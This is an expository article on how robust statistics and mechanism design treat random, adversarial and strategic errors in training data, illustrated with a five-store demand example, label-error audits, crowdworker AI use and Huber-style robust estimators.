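# Strategic data providers and robust statistics: when self-interest changes the learning problem

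## What do the two frameworks assume about bad training data?

Robust statistics and mechanism design both address a common practical problem: someone fits a model or computes an estimate from data that other people supplied, and some of the data are wrong. Researchers in robust statistics, a field that dates from the 1960s, look for estimates that a limited amount of bad data cannot move far, whatever made the data bad. Mechanism design is a branch of economics whose practitioners set the rules of an auction, a vote or, more recently, a learning procedure so that self-interested people do best by reporting what they know.

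In both frameworks, the learner is whoever collects the data and fits the model, and a provider is a person, firm or program that supplies some of the data. Many papers use "agent" or "source" instead of "provider".

### Estimators, losses and five stores

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at an unknown quantity. The mean and the median are both estimators. A loss function measures how far a guess or a prediction misses. Squared loss is the square of the gap, and absolute loss is the size of the gap. The choice of loss matters because the mean of a set of values is the number with the lowest total squared loss, while the median has the lowest total absolute loss.

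For example, a head office might have to send the same quantity of a product to each of five stores. In hundreds of units, the stores need 2, 4, 5, 6 and 18. Each manager can report any need from 0 to 20 and wants the common quantity to be as close as possible to the store's true need. If everyone is honest and head office sends the mean, 7, the squared errors are 25, 9, 4, 1 and 121, which add up to 160. If it sends the median, 5, the squared errors add up to 180. The median does better on absolute error, with a total of 18 compared with 22 for the mean.

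The example simplifies one about the fashion chain Zara in *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010). Zara forecast each store's weekly demand partly from the requests of store managers, whose pay depended largely on their own store's sales.

Statistical analysis usually assumes independent sampling, meaning that every data point is drawn from the same unknown distribution and no draw affects any other. Under that assumption, the mean of n draws from a population with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ²/n, so doubling the data halves this error. The mean is therefore consistent, which means its error goes to zero as the data grow. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) population the median is also consistent, but its expected squared error is about (π/2)·σ²/n, so it needs roughly 57 per cent more data for the same accuracy. Caragiannis, Procaccia and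 Shah (2016) use this figure in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* to show how little a learner may lose by giving up the mean.

In many learning problems, each data point pairs features, such as a description of a house, with a label, such as its price, and the learner wants a function that predicts labels from features. The standard method is to choose, from some class of candidate functions, the one with the lowest average loss on the sample. This works because the sample resembles the population, which is no longer true when the data are bad.

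### Three kinds of error

What separates random, adversarial and strategic error is what the error may depend on. The size of the mistake is no guide.

Random error occurs by chance, regardless of the learner's rule or anyone's interests. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) sorts models of label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. In the simplest model, each yes-or-no label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. In Massart noise, the probability varies from one example to the next, as it would if annotators made more mistakes on borderline cases. In class-conditional noise, it varies with the true label. Errors can therefore fall mostly or even entirely in one direction and still count as random in the sense used here.

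The simplest model is mild because its noise preserves the ranking of candidate functions by error rate. Suppose a function is wrong on a fraction R of clean examples. It disagrees with the noisy label when it is wrong and the label did not flip, which has probability (1 − η)R, or when it is right and the label flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). The sum is η + (1 − 2η)R, which rises with R because η is below one half. With η at 20 per cent, functions with clean error rates of 5 and 10 per cent have noisy error rates of 23 and 26 per cent. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the learner needs more data to detect it.

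Adversarial error is error that an opponent is assumed to choose to do the learner the most harm. The error may depend on the learner's rule and on the data, and models differ in how much the opponent can see. In the oldest model, from the statistician Peter Huber, the opponent picks a bad distribution before the data are drawn and cannot react to the draws. Each data point comes from that distribution with probability ε, the contamination fraction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger opponent, who inspects the whole sample and replaces up to a fraction ε of it with arbitrary points. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) specifies that this opponent may know the original data, the true model and the learner's algorithm.

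Learning theorists make a similar distinction for labelled data. Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples the opponent may corrupt. Under nasty noise, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes it, the opponent sees the entire clean data set and then chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos uses the same distinction to separate poisoning, in which an attacker with a budget chooses the targets, from noise, which can occur only where chance allows.

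Robust statistics does not require a real adversary. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists innocent causes of contamination, such as a curator's mistakes or a statistical model that does not quite fit, alongside deliberate attacks. Researchers assume an adversary to prove statements that hold in the worst case, and therefore in every milder case.

Strategic error is error that a provider introduces or leaves in out of self-interest. Like adversarial error, it can depend on the learner's rule, but only through the rule's effect on the provider's payoff. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) treats every opponent as maximising some payoff and defines an adversary as one whose payoff equals the learner's loss. The paper studies opponents who alter a classifier's inputs at prediction time, but the definition also applies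 to those who alter its training data. Opponents with other payoffs have no reason to cause many of the errors an adversary might. For example, a seller on an online marketplace has reason to make a product look better than it is, but not worse.

The fourth store, which needs 6, illustrates the three kinds. Head office uses the mean, and the other four reports are honest.

- A clerk means to type 6 and types 16. Every store gets 9.
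- A saboteur who wants the total squared error as high as possible takes over the report and sends 20. Every store gets 9.8.
- The store's own manager, who would get 7 by being honest, sends 1. Every store gets 6, which is what this manager wanted.

Suppose head office announces the median instead. The clerk's random error is unaffected by the new rule, so that report is still 16. The adversarial error changes, because a report of 20 would now leave the median at 5, so the saboteur sends 0 instead and lowers it to 4. The strategic error disappears, because the manager no longer has a reason to lie. A report above 6 would leave the median at 5, and a report below 5 would move it further from 6.

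That last possibility drew computer scientists to the strategic model. Dekel and colleagues contrast their aim of designing algorithms that discourage people from adding noise with earlier work on algorithms that tolerate random or adversarial noise. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, describe strategic noise as a middle ground between random and adversarial noise. The advantage, they argue, is that a learner who aligns the incentives correctly could obtain uncontaminated data if the model's assumptions hold. Hossain and Shah (2020), in *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression*, also treat strategic noise as a middle ground, calling the random model too benign and the adversarial one too pessimistic.

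Strategic providers fall between honest and adversarial ones in motive, but not necessarily in how much bad data they supply. An adversarial model allows any motive but caps the share of bad data, ε, which Diakonikolas and Kane take to be below one half. A strategic model restricts the motive but usually sets no cap, and Hossain and Shah allow every provider to misreport at once. So a data set in which every report is false can fall within mechanism design but outside robust statistics, while a single provider who simply wants the model to fail falls within robust statistics but outside mechanism design.

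### Mechanisms, equilibria and breakdown

A mechanism is a learning rule, together with any payments, viewed as the rules of a game among the providers. "Send everyone the mean of the reports" is a mechanism without payments. What providers will do in the game depends on their preferences, which are commonly assumed to be single-peaked. This means that each provider, like the store managers, has a favourite outcome and likes other outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side.

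A mechanism is strategyproof if no provider can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The mean is not strategyproof, since the manager gained by sending 1 instead of 6. The median is strategyproof for any number of stores and any needs, provided the learner fixes in advance which of the two middle values to use when the number of reports is even. Group strategyproofness is the stricter condition that no coalition can misreport so that some member gains and none loses.

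Most rules in everyday use are not strategyproof, so we need another way to describe the reports that providers settle on. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per provider, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own. Honest reporting by all five managers is always a Nash equilibrium under a strategyproof mechanism, but it is not one under the mean, because the fourth manager would gain by misreporting. Under a strategyproof mechanism, a manager can report honestly without knowing or guessing anything about the other four, whereas an equilibrium strategy is a good choice only if the others play their equilibrium strategies too.

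Robust statisticians measure an estimator's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of arbitrary data that can push the estimate anywhere. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the standard values of 1/(N + 1) for the mean of N good points and one half for the median. The mean's value is the worst possible, because a single added point can move the mean any distance if it is far enough out. The breakdown point is less informative in the store example, where reports must lie between 0 and 20, so one false report can shift the mean of five by at most 4.

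Neither strategyproofness nor a high breakdown point is enough by itself. Suppose head office ignores all reports and always sends 10. No manager can gain by lying, so the rule is strategyproof, and no amount of bad data can change its output, so its breakdown point is 1. But its total squared error on the five stores is 205, worse than both the mean and the median, and the error would be far larger if every store needed 2. Each framework therefore also requires accuracy, which the two define differently.

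### How strategic models differ from one another

Random and adversarial models assume little about the people who provide the data, but strategic models have to assume a good deal, and their assumptions differ. Chen and colleagues classify strategic models along three axes: what a provider can manipulate, what the provider wants, and whether the learner can pay, together with how strong a guarantee of honesty the learner gets.

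On the first axis, the store managers misreport labels. Dekel and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also study misreported labels, treating features as public and labels as private. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys a separate and larger literature on features. In that literature, the learner first announces a decision rule, and people then change their features in response, as loan applicants do when they open extra credit accounts to raise a credit score. Each person weighs the value of the decision against the money or effort the change requires. Some changes are pure gaming, but others, such as studying harder before an exam, make the person better qualified. The example of the five stores has no counterpart to this kind of improvement.

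A provider may also put in less effort instead of lying. In *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014) design payments for workers who must exert effort to label examples, minimising a weighted sum of the money spent and the estimation error. These workers have no interest in the resulting estimate, whereas the providers in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) all want to know the same unknown means. Each provider chooses how much data to collect at its own expense, what to submit to the common pool, and whether to accept the estimate it receives.

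The second axis, what the provider wants, has at least four settings.

- A favourable prediction. This covers two quite different wishes. A store manager wants the output to be accurate for that one store, so managers pull in different directions. A loan applicant wants a yes, and so does every other applicant.
- Money, net of the effort that earning it takes.
- Privacy. A provider may blur or withhold data because disclosure itself is a cost, even with no interest in the model.
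- Somebody else's failure. A competitor who profits when the model does badly has a payoff that moves with the learner's loss, and here, by the argument of Ehrenberg and colleagues, strategic error turns into adversarial error.

The third axis is payments. A learner with money can buy effort or compensate a provider for an unwelcome outcome, but in many settings the learner cannot pay. For these settings, Procaccia and Tennenholtz's *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money* proposed accepting a slightly worse value of the objective in exchange for truthfulness. Head office makes such a trade when it accepts a total squared error of 180 instead of 160. Guarantees of honesty also vary in strength. Strategyproofness is a strong guarantee. Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility is weaker, because it makes honesty the best choice only on average over a provider's beliefs about the others, and only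 if the others are also honest.

A result that holds under one set of assumptions about bad data seldom holds under another. Using the median gives the store managers no reason to misreport, because their preferences are single-peaked and they can change only the label. But it doesn't motivate a worker to check the stockroom before answering if they would rather avoid the effort.

### Two meanings of a guarantee

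Robust statistics assumes a truth that exists independently of the data, such as the unknown mean μ of a population. An opponent corrupts a fraction ε of n points drawn from that population, and the learner estimates μ from the result. Theorems in this framework bound the distance between the estimate and μ, with high probability, in terms of n and ε. The bound does not shrink to zero as n grows. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that no estimator is consistent under this contamination, because two populations with slightly different means can produce exactly the same data after corruption.

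Much of mechanism design without payments has no μ. Chen and colleagues assume no statistical process behind the data points and state that their results hold however the points arose. The benchmark is the best fit to the providers' own true values. OPT is the lowest total loss that any permitted prediction could achieve on those values, and the theorem bounds the mechanism's loss by c times OPT for every possible set of true values. The smallest such c is the approximation ratio. On the five stores, the median's loss is 180/160, or 1.125, times OPT. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) call the ratio the price of strategyproofness. In *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, they show that the median's ratio is never above 2 when the prediction is a single common number and the loss is squared. For rules that are not strategyproof, Hossain and Shah use a related ratio,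 the price of anarchy, which is the worst equilibrium loss divided by the best loss attainable with honest data.

The two frameworks differ in how they treat the 18. Suppose the five numbers were readings of one physical quantity whose true value is 5, and the fifth instrument was faulty. The mean would be off by 2 and the median would be exactly right, so it helps that the median ignores how far out the 18 lies. But in the example, the 18 belongs to a store with real customers. The median is 13 too low for that store, and ignoring the distance makes the total squared error 20 higher than it would be with the mean. A learner cannot determine from the numbers alone which of these situations it faces.

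Neither guarantee implies the other. A mechanism that elicits honest reports and fits them as closely as possible will still return a bad forecast if all five managers sincerely misjudge demand. An approximation ratio does not measure the accuracy of honest opinions. Robust statistics would not help head office either, because every report is off, not just a minority.

Some work falls between the two frameworks. Dekel and colleagues use random sampling, but each provider has a private view of which labels are right and which inputs matter, and the learner aims for a low average loss across those views. In their example, a search engine pays people to rate results for the query "Jaguar". An animal lover and a car enthusiast disagree about the right ratings, and each has a motive to exaggerate. The learner can use the samples to estimate the raters' views, but the model doesn't address whether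 those views are correct.

Caragiannis and colleagues come closest to joining the two kinds of guarantee. They imagine a building whose occupants each have an ideal temperature, drawn independently from a population. The manager wants to set the temperature to the population mean, but each occupant wants it near their own ideal, so there is both a true parameter to estimate and a motive to lie. If the population is Gaussian, using the median increases the squared error only by the factor of π/2 mentioned earlier. If the population can have any distribution between 0 and 1, the median can do much worse. If slightly more than half the occupants want 0 and the rest want 1, the population mean is just under one half but the median is 0, so the squared error is about 1/4 no matter how many people answer the survey. Caragiannis and colleagues find the truthful estimators with the smallest worst-case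 error, which is 1/16 in the limit of unlimited data. Because this error does not reach zero, consistency is lost, as it is under contamination, even though every occupant answers honestly.

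## Which errors in real data are random, hostile or strategic?

Random, adversarial and strategic errors have different causes, but a data set does not record those causes. To tell the errors apart, an analyst has to know both the right answer and what the provider stood to gain, and few studies measure both. Audits of label errors cover hundreds of thousands of items but rarely examine motive. There is much less evidence that providers skew their reports to influence a fitted model, and theorists rely heavily on evidence from one clothing chain and one laboratory experiment.

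### Zara's store managers

Under Zara's old distribution process, each store manager received a weekly list of the products in the central warehouse and replied with the quantity they wanted in each size. A warehouse team then adjusted the requests, usually downwards, to fit the stock. Caro and Gallien (2007), who helped Zara replace this process, describe it in *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network*. They believe that because managers' pay was based on sales, managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected that a top seller would run short.

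Here every manager who expects a cut gains by asking for more, whereas managers in the five-store example had reasons to misreport in different directions. If the warehouse is likely to fill half of each request, a manager who needs 10 shirts should ask for 20.

The passage gives a belief and a reason for it, but no count of inflated requests. Caro and colleagues repeated the belief in a 2010 article, *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, and Dekel and colleagues quote it as a belief. By 2026, Huang and colleagues were stating as fact that managers frequently inflated their requests, citing the same article. *Combining Art With Science, Zara Competes With 'Fast Fashion'*, a trade-press account from SupplyChainBrain, describes the requests as guesswork about what would sell, with no limit on quantities, so an optimistic manager could have sent in the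 same number as a calculating one.

Zara's new process raised sales by 3 to 4 per cent in a controlled field experiment. But the process changed the whole method of allocation, adding demand forecasts and an optimisation model, so we can't infer from the gain how much inflated requests had been costing.

### A regression game in the laboratory

The laboratory evidence is more direct, because the experimenters knew the true values. In *Strategic behavior in regressions*, Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012) put 96 University of Valencia undergraduates in groups of eight for 48 rounds. In each round, each participant had a publicly known income between 2 and 16 and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus a random draw with a standard deviation of 2. Participants reported their contributions, and software fitted a line to the eight reports. Each participant earned 5 units minus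 the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them, with a minimum of zero.

Half the groups played under ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. The other half played under the resistant line, which extends the median to two dimensions. To fit it, the software joined each of the three lowest-income reports to each of the three highest-income ones and used medians of the nine resulting slopes. A participant whose true value lies above this line cannot pull it up by reporting a higher number, and a report below the line can only push it further away, so participants never gain by lying.

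The average gap between report and truth was 2.79 units under least squares and 1.32 under the resistant line. Least squares also described the population less accurately, with an average slope of 0.80, compared with 0.96 for the resistant line and a true slope of 1. Least squares would have paid participants more if everyone had been honest, but they actually earned 2.91 units a round under least squares and 3.26 under the resistant line. The abstract of the journal version, also titled *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014), claims only that participants never earn less under the resistant line.

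Participants gained nothing from the 1.32 units of misreporting, so confusion or experimentation probably explains it. If they were equally confused under least squares, only about 1.47 of the 2.79 units under that rule, just over half, was a response to the rule. An analyst who treated every false report as strategic would then have estimated the strategic effect at roughly twice its actual size.

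The experiment is a limited guide to real providers. Each rule had only six independent groups, and the instructions for least squares included a worked example in which a participant raised their payoff from 0.7 to 3.9 by reporting 2.3 instead of 10. The experiment therefore shows what people do once they know that a rule can be gamed, but not how many would discover this themselves. Even so, Huang and colleagues lead with Zara and this experiment as behavioural evidence when they argue that strategyproof regression matters in practice.

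### Mistakes that serve nobody

Label audits have far larger samples. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used to compare image classifiers since 2010. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel its validation set and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images also show objects from several classes, but the original data set allows only one label per image, usually taken from the search query that found it. One of the wrong labels calls a sidewinder a Saharan horned viper, and it is hard to see who would gain from confusing two snakes that non-experts can hardly tell apart.

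The measured error rate depends on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared two independent relabellings of the same 50,000 images. The estimated share of wrong labels was 11.1 per cent in one and 15.7 per cent in the other, and the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images. For CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, Guo puts the share at 0.8 per cent. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports error rates above 50 per cent in two benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query.

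Error rates can vary widely within a data set. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in a standard benchmark for document classification. They found that 10.5 per cent had the wrong label, with rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for résumés to 31.3 per cent for letters. The benchmark was originally released without written definitions of its 16 categories. Its documents came from an archive of tobacco litigation released in 2006, nine years before the benchmark, so whoever indexed them was not trying to influence a document classifier.

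These errors are random in the sense used here, but far from evenly spread. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes using 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another, with a second round two months later. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the inferred consensus, and estimated how much the odds of error varied by item, annotator and round. Items accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance assigned to these three sources. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error, but that figure is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

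They then redefined an error as a label that the same annotator later rejected. Under this definition, almost none of the variation came from the items, and the differences between annotators became large. The same four people can therefore look like careful workers facing hard questions or like workers who vary widely in reliability, depending on which labels are treated as correct.

### Low effort and borrowed answers

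A worker who answers without reading, or pastes in a chatbot's answer, may not care about the resulting model. Such errors still count as strategic, because the worker leaves them in to save time. They are much more common in some data sources than in others.

The best measurements come from Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 1 per cent of the submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. About 68 per cent of the workers had used it at least once.

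Self-reports gave a much lower figure. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11 per cent of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study. The estimate was 14 per cent when workers were asked only how many statements on a list were true, a method that hides individual answers. All 408 donors used ChatGPT weekly, as did about 63 per cent of the surveyed workers. If the donors are typical of weekly users, at least 43 per cent of all workers have used ChatGPT on a study, about three times the higher survey estimate. The 1 per cent figure could also be too low, because three-quarters of the donors regularly used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues did not observe.

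Other platforms may be much worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey with 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10 per cent of responses on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. The samples were small, and they could not confirm which answers came from a model. But if the Mechanical Turk figure is even roughly right, most answers there are bad, which violates the assumption in robust statistics that bad data are a minority.

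Two smaller studies fit this picture but add little precision. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers about crowdsourcing, 9 of 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions did not forbid. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports significantly more AI-generated answers in surveys run after 2022 than in earlier ones, across seven studies. The earlier surveys serve as a control because ChatGPT did not yet exist, so most answers a detector flags in them are probably false alarms.

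### Campaigns and sabotage

There are famous examples of hostile data but few measurements of how common it is. In the early 2000s, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until Google returned it as the top result for that phrase. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within a day of its launch because it was posting abuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, so it is unclear how much the bot had learned from users.

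Such cases show that people organise to change a system's output, but we can't use them to estimate what fraction of the data will be contaminated. Experiments in which researchers poison their own training data don't provide that estimate either, because they measure how much damage an attack could do.

The bloggers are also hard to classify. They wanted one result to change and had no stake in Google's accuracy on other searches. Ehrenberg and colleagues define an adversary as someone whose payoff is the learner's loss, so by their definition the bloggers were strategic providers. A shop owner who buys five-star reviews is strategic for the same reason. Treating every coordinated campaign as adversarial means preparing for errors that these people have no reason to make.

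### Telling the kinds apart

If providers are misreporting out of self-interest, their errors should favor their interests. To check this, an analyst needs the true values, which may be missing where the motive to misreport is strongest. Zara's stores do not take orders for products they have run out of, so when the warehouse cuts a request and the store then sells out, nobody learns how many more it would have sold. An analyst could instead compare a manager's requests for similar products when stock was plentiful and when it was scarce. But a manager who is too optimistic about fashionable items would also over-order the ones that run short. One-sided errors are weak evidence on their own, because class-conditional noise is also one-sided.

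Correlation between providers is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing anyone's motive, but its meaning is less clear. If two annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each independently gets 10 per cent wrong, they will both be wrong on 1 per cent. If both copy an AI assistant that gets 10 per cent wrong, they will both be wrong on 10 per cent, even with no contact between them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026), which examines how to pay for effort when annotators have such an assistant, models copying as the laziest strategy. But two honest annotators who cannot tell a sidewinder from a horned viper will also repeatedly make the same mistake.

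Correlated errors therefore point to a common cause, which may be collusion, a shared tool or shared confusion. The pattern of errors can help distinguish these causes. Confusion should produce errors mainly on ambiguous items, copying from a shared tool should reproduce that tool's known mistakes, and colluders may agree on a wrong answer even when the question is easy. Low correlation doesn't rule out strategy. The animal lover and the car enthusiast who rate results for "Jaguar" bias the ratings in opposite directions, and a worker who clicks at random to save time produces errors that look like independent noise.

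Errors may also be concentrated in a few providers. On Prolific, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them lowered the rate from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A learner who can identify such people in advance can remove most of the problem without knowing why they do it. But concentration doesn't show that the providers are hostile, since an untrained annotator would stand out in the same way. Errors spread across many providers can still be strategic, as at Zara, where all the managers had the same reason to inflate their requests.

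Errors concentrated in particular items are even easier to misread. Guo looked at the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent of the whole set. This is probably because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong, so selecting images that every classifier got wrong also selects for bad labels. Someone who saw only these images might instead suspect that an opponent had chosen which examples to corrupt.

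The strongest test is to change the payment or the learning rule while keeping the task and the mix of people the same, as Perote and colleagues did. Random error doesn't depend on the rule, so a systematic response to the change is evidence that the errors aren't purely random. It doesn't exclude sabotage, because saboteurs also adapt, as the one in the store example did. Strategic providers should be distinguishable because their misreports shrink when lying no longer benefits them.

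This test gives less clear results outside the laboratory. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they suspected less AI use but got worse data. Workers may have switched to another way of saving effort. We can't tell from Prolific's records how workers respond to a penalty, because AI use was hardly ever penalised. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 per cent of the rest. They paid in all 60 cases where the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record.

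## What does robust statistics guarantee when motives are unknown?

A learner can rely on the theorems of robust statistics without knowing whether bad data come from carelessness, self-interest or sabotage, as long as the share of bad data stays under a stated cap and the good data fit the assumed model. The error bound depends on that share and on what else the learner can assume about the data.

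### One bad report among five

Suppose the manager of the fifth store means to type 18 but types 1,000, and the software does not check the range. The mean of the five reports rises from 7 to 203.4, while the median stays at 5.

Head office might prefer to delete outliers and then take the mean. A common rule is to drop any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. But the 1,000 also raises the standard deviation to 445, so it lies only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the rule keeps it. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, warns that several outliers can also mask one another. Deleting good points or keeping bad ones leaves data that no longer follow the assumed distribution.

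Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, gave the problem its standard form. The statistician John Tukey had recently pointed out that slight departures from a normal distribution can ruin the mean. In Huber's model, most observations follow a normal distribution Φ around the unknown value, but a fraction ε come from some other distribution H. The data as a whole then follow

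F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

The statistician knows ε but not H. In Diakonikolas and Kane's model, a stronger opponent replaces points after seeing the sample, and can therefore delete good data selectively as well as add bad data.

In Huber's model, contamination shifts the median most when all the bad points lie far to one side, say the right. Half of the data must lie below the new median b, and all of that half is clean, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where ε is the fraction of bad points. If ε is 10 per cent, Φ(b) is 0.556 and b is about 0.14 standard deviations. An opponent who can replace points can shift the median further by moving the lowest tenth of the sample to the far right. The new median is then the 60th percentile of the original clean data, a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations.

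| Share of bad data (ε) | Largest shift if bad points are added | Largest shift if good points are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the clean data. They grow slowly at first, then without limit as ε approaches one half, the median's breakdown point.

### Why more data does not help

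No other estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 in Huber's model. Suppose two normal curves with standard deviation 1 are centred at −0.14 and +0.14. A line that follows the higher curve at each point has an area of 1.11 under it. Multiplying the line's height by 0.9 brings the area to 1, which gives a probability distribution, Y.

Y could have arisen in two ways. Either 90 per cent of the data come from the left-hand normal curve and the bad 10 per cent fill the gap to the right of zero, or 90 per cent come from the right-hand curve and the bad data fill the gap to the left. Even if we knew Y exactly from an infinite sample, we couldn't tell which is true, so any estimate is at least 0.14 away from one of the two possible means. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that the error is at least of order ε for normal data in any number of dimensions.

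The mean of 51 clean observations also has a typical error of 0.14. So in the worst case, a million reports, a tenth of which may be bad, give about as accurate an estimate of the mean as 51 reports known to be good.

The floor is higher if the learner knows less about the good data. Bad points can look like the rare, extreme values of a distribution, and if the learner cannot rule such values out, the bad points can move the mean a long way. When the learner knows only that the variance is at most σ², the floor is of order σ√ε. Cutting the bad share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent then reduces the floor by a factor of about three, compared with ten for normal data. If the learner assumes nothing about the good data, the error has no bound.

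### Huber's game against nature

Huber concentrated on variance. He assumed that H is symmetric around the true value, so that contamination makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. He looked for the estimator with the lowest worst-case variance.

*Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) describes robust estimation as a zero-sum game between a statistician, who chooses the estimator, and "nature", which chooses the distribution of errors. The statistician loses, and nature gains, an amount equal to the estimate's variance in large samples.

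Huber's solution is to choose the estimate that minimises the total of a loss ρ, where t is the gap between an observation and the estimate:

- ρ(t) = t²/2 when |t| is at most k
- ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 when |t| is larger.

Observations within a cut-off k of the estimate count as they do for the mean, and more distant ones count as they do for the median. When ε is zero, k is infinite and the estimate is the mean. As ε approaches 1, k falls to zero and the estimate becomes the median.

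With ε at 10 per cent, k is 1.14 standard deviations, and Huber's estimator has a variance of at most 1.49 times σ²/n for any symmetric contaminating distribution. The median's worst case is 1.94 times σ²/n, and the mean's variance has no upper limit. On clean data, Huber's estimator has 8 per cent more variance than the mean, while the median has 57 per cent more.

Nature's best reply is a distribution that is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails. This surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier tails. But once an observation is more than k away from the estimate, moving it further out does not increase its pull. Nature's choice of distribution and the statistician's choice of estimator form a Nash equilibrium.

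The equilibrium applies only to providers who want a noisy estimate. If Zara's managers inflated their requests, their errors all went in the same direction, which a symmetric H rules out. The shift in the table is the relevant limit for such errors, but it holds only if a minority of managers inflate. If all of them add 10 to their requests, the median also rises by 10, and the data look exactly like honest data from stores that need 10 more.

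The order of moves matters in other versions of the game. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) contrasts robust statistics, where the statistician responds after nature corrupts the data, with a problem where the statistician decides using clean data before nature moves. The second problem is harder for the statistician and resembles that of a lender who announces a rule before applicants change their features.

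### Many dimensions

Most models have more than one parameter. Suppose each data point consists of d independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner wants to estimate all d means. The obvious method is to take the median of each measurement separately. The same bad points can then shift every median by 0.14, which by Pythagoras' theorem puts the estimate 0.14√d from the true means, or 1.4 when d is 100.

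Several other ways of extending the median have the same problem. The Tukey median avoids it by considering every direction at once, which keeps the error at order ε. But computing it is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method exists unless P = NP.

Discarding points that lie too far from the centre doesn't solve the problem either. In 100 dimensions, a typical clean point is already about 10 standard deviations from the true mean, because small deviations in 100 measurements add up. An opponent can put 10 per cent of the points at that distance, all in one direction. None of them is far enough out to be discarded, but together they move the mean by 1 standard deviation.

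The bad points can be detected because they increase the variance. Clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction, but the variance along the line where the bad points lie is now nearly 10. In general, if a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must be δ/ε away on average in the direction of the shift, and they add at least δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. A large shift in the mean therefore always causes a visible increase in variance.

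The filtering algorithm uses this fact. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe for normal data with known variance, it works as follows.

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the measurements vary together, and find its top eigenvector. This is the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean of the remaining points.
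3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution allows, and remove the points beyond it.
4. Go back to the first step with the points that are left.

Some good points are lost, but they make up less than a third of the points removed in any round, so the sample gets cleaner each time. Any bad points that remain at the end do little harm, because those scattered in many directions largely cancel out and those that lie in the same direction would have raised the variance.

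The final error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), regardless of the number of dimensions, d. When ε is 10 per cent, that expression is about 0.15. The number of data points needed is proportional to d/ε². If the learner knows only an upper bound, σ², on the variance, a randomised version of the algorithm achieves an error of order σ√ε, the smallest order possible.

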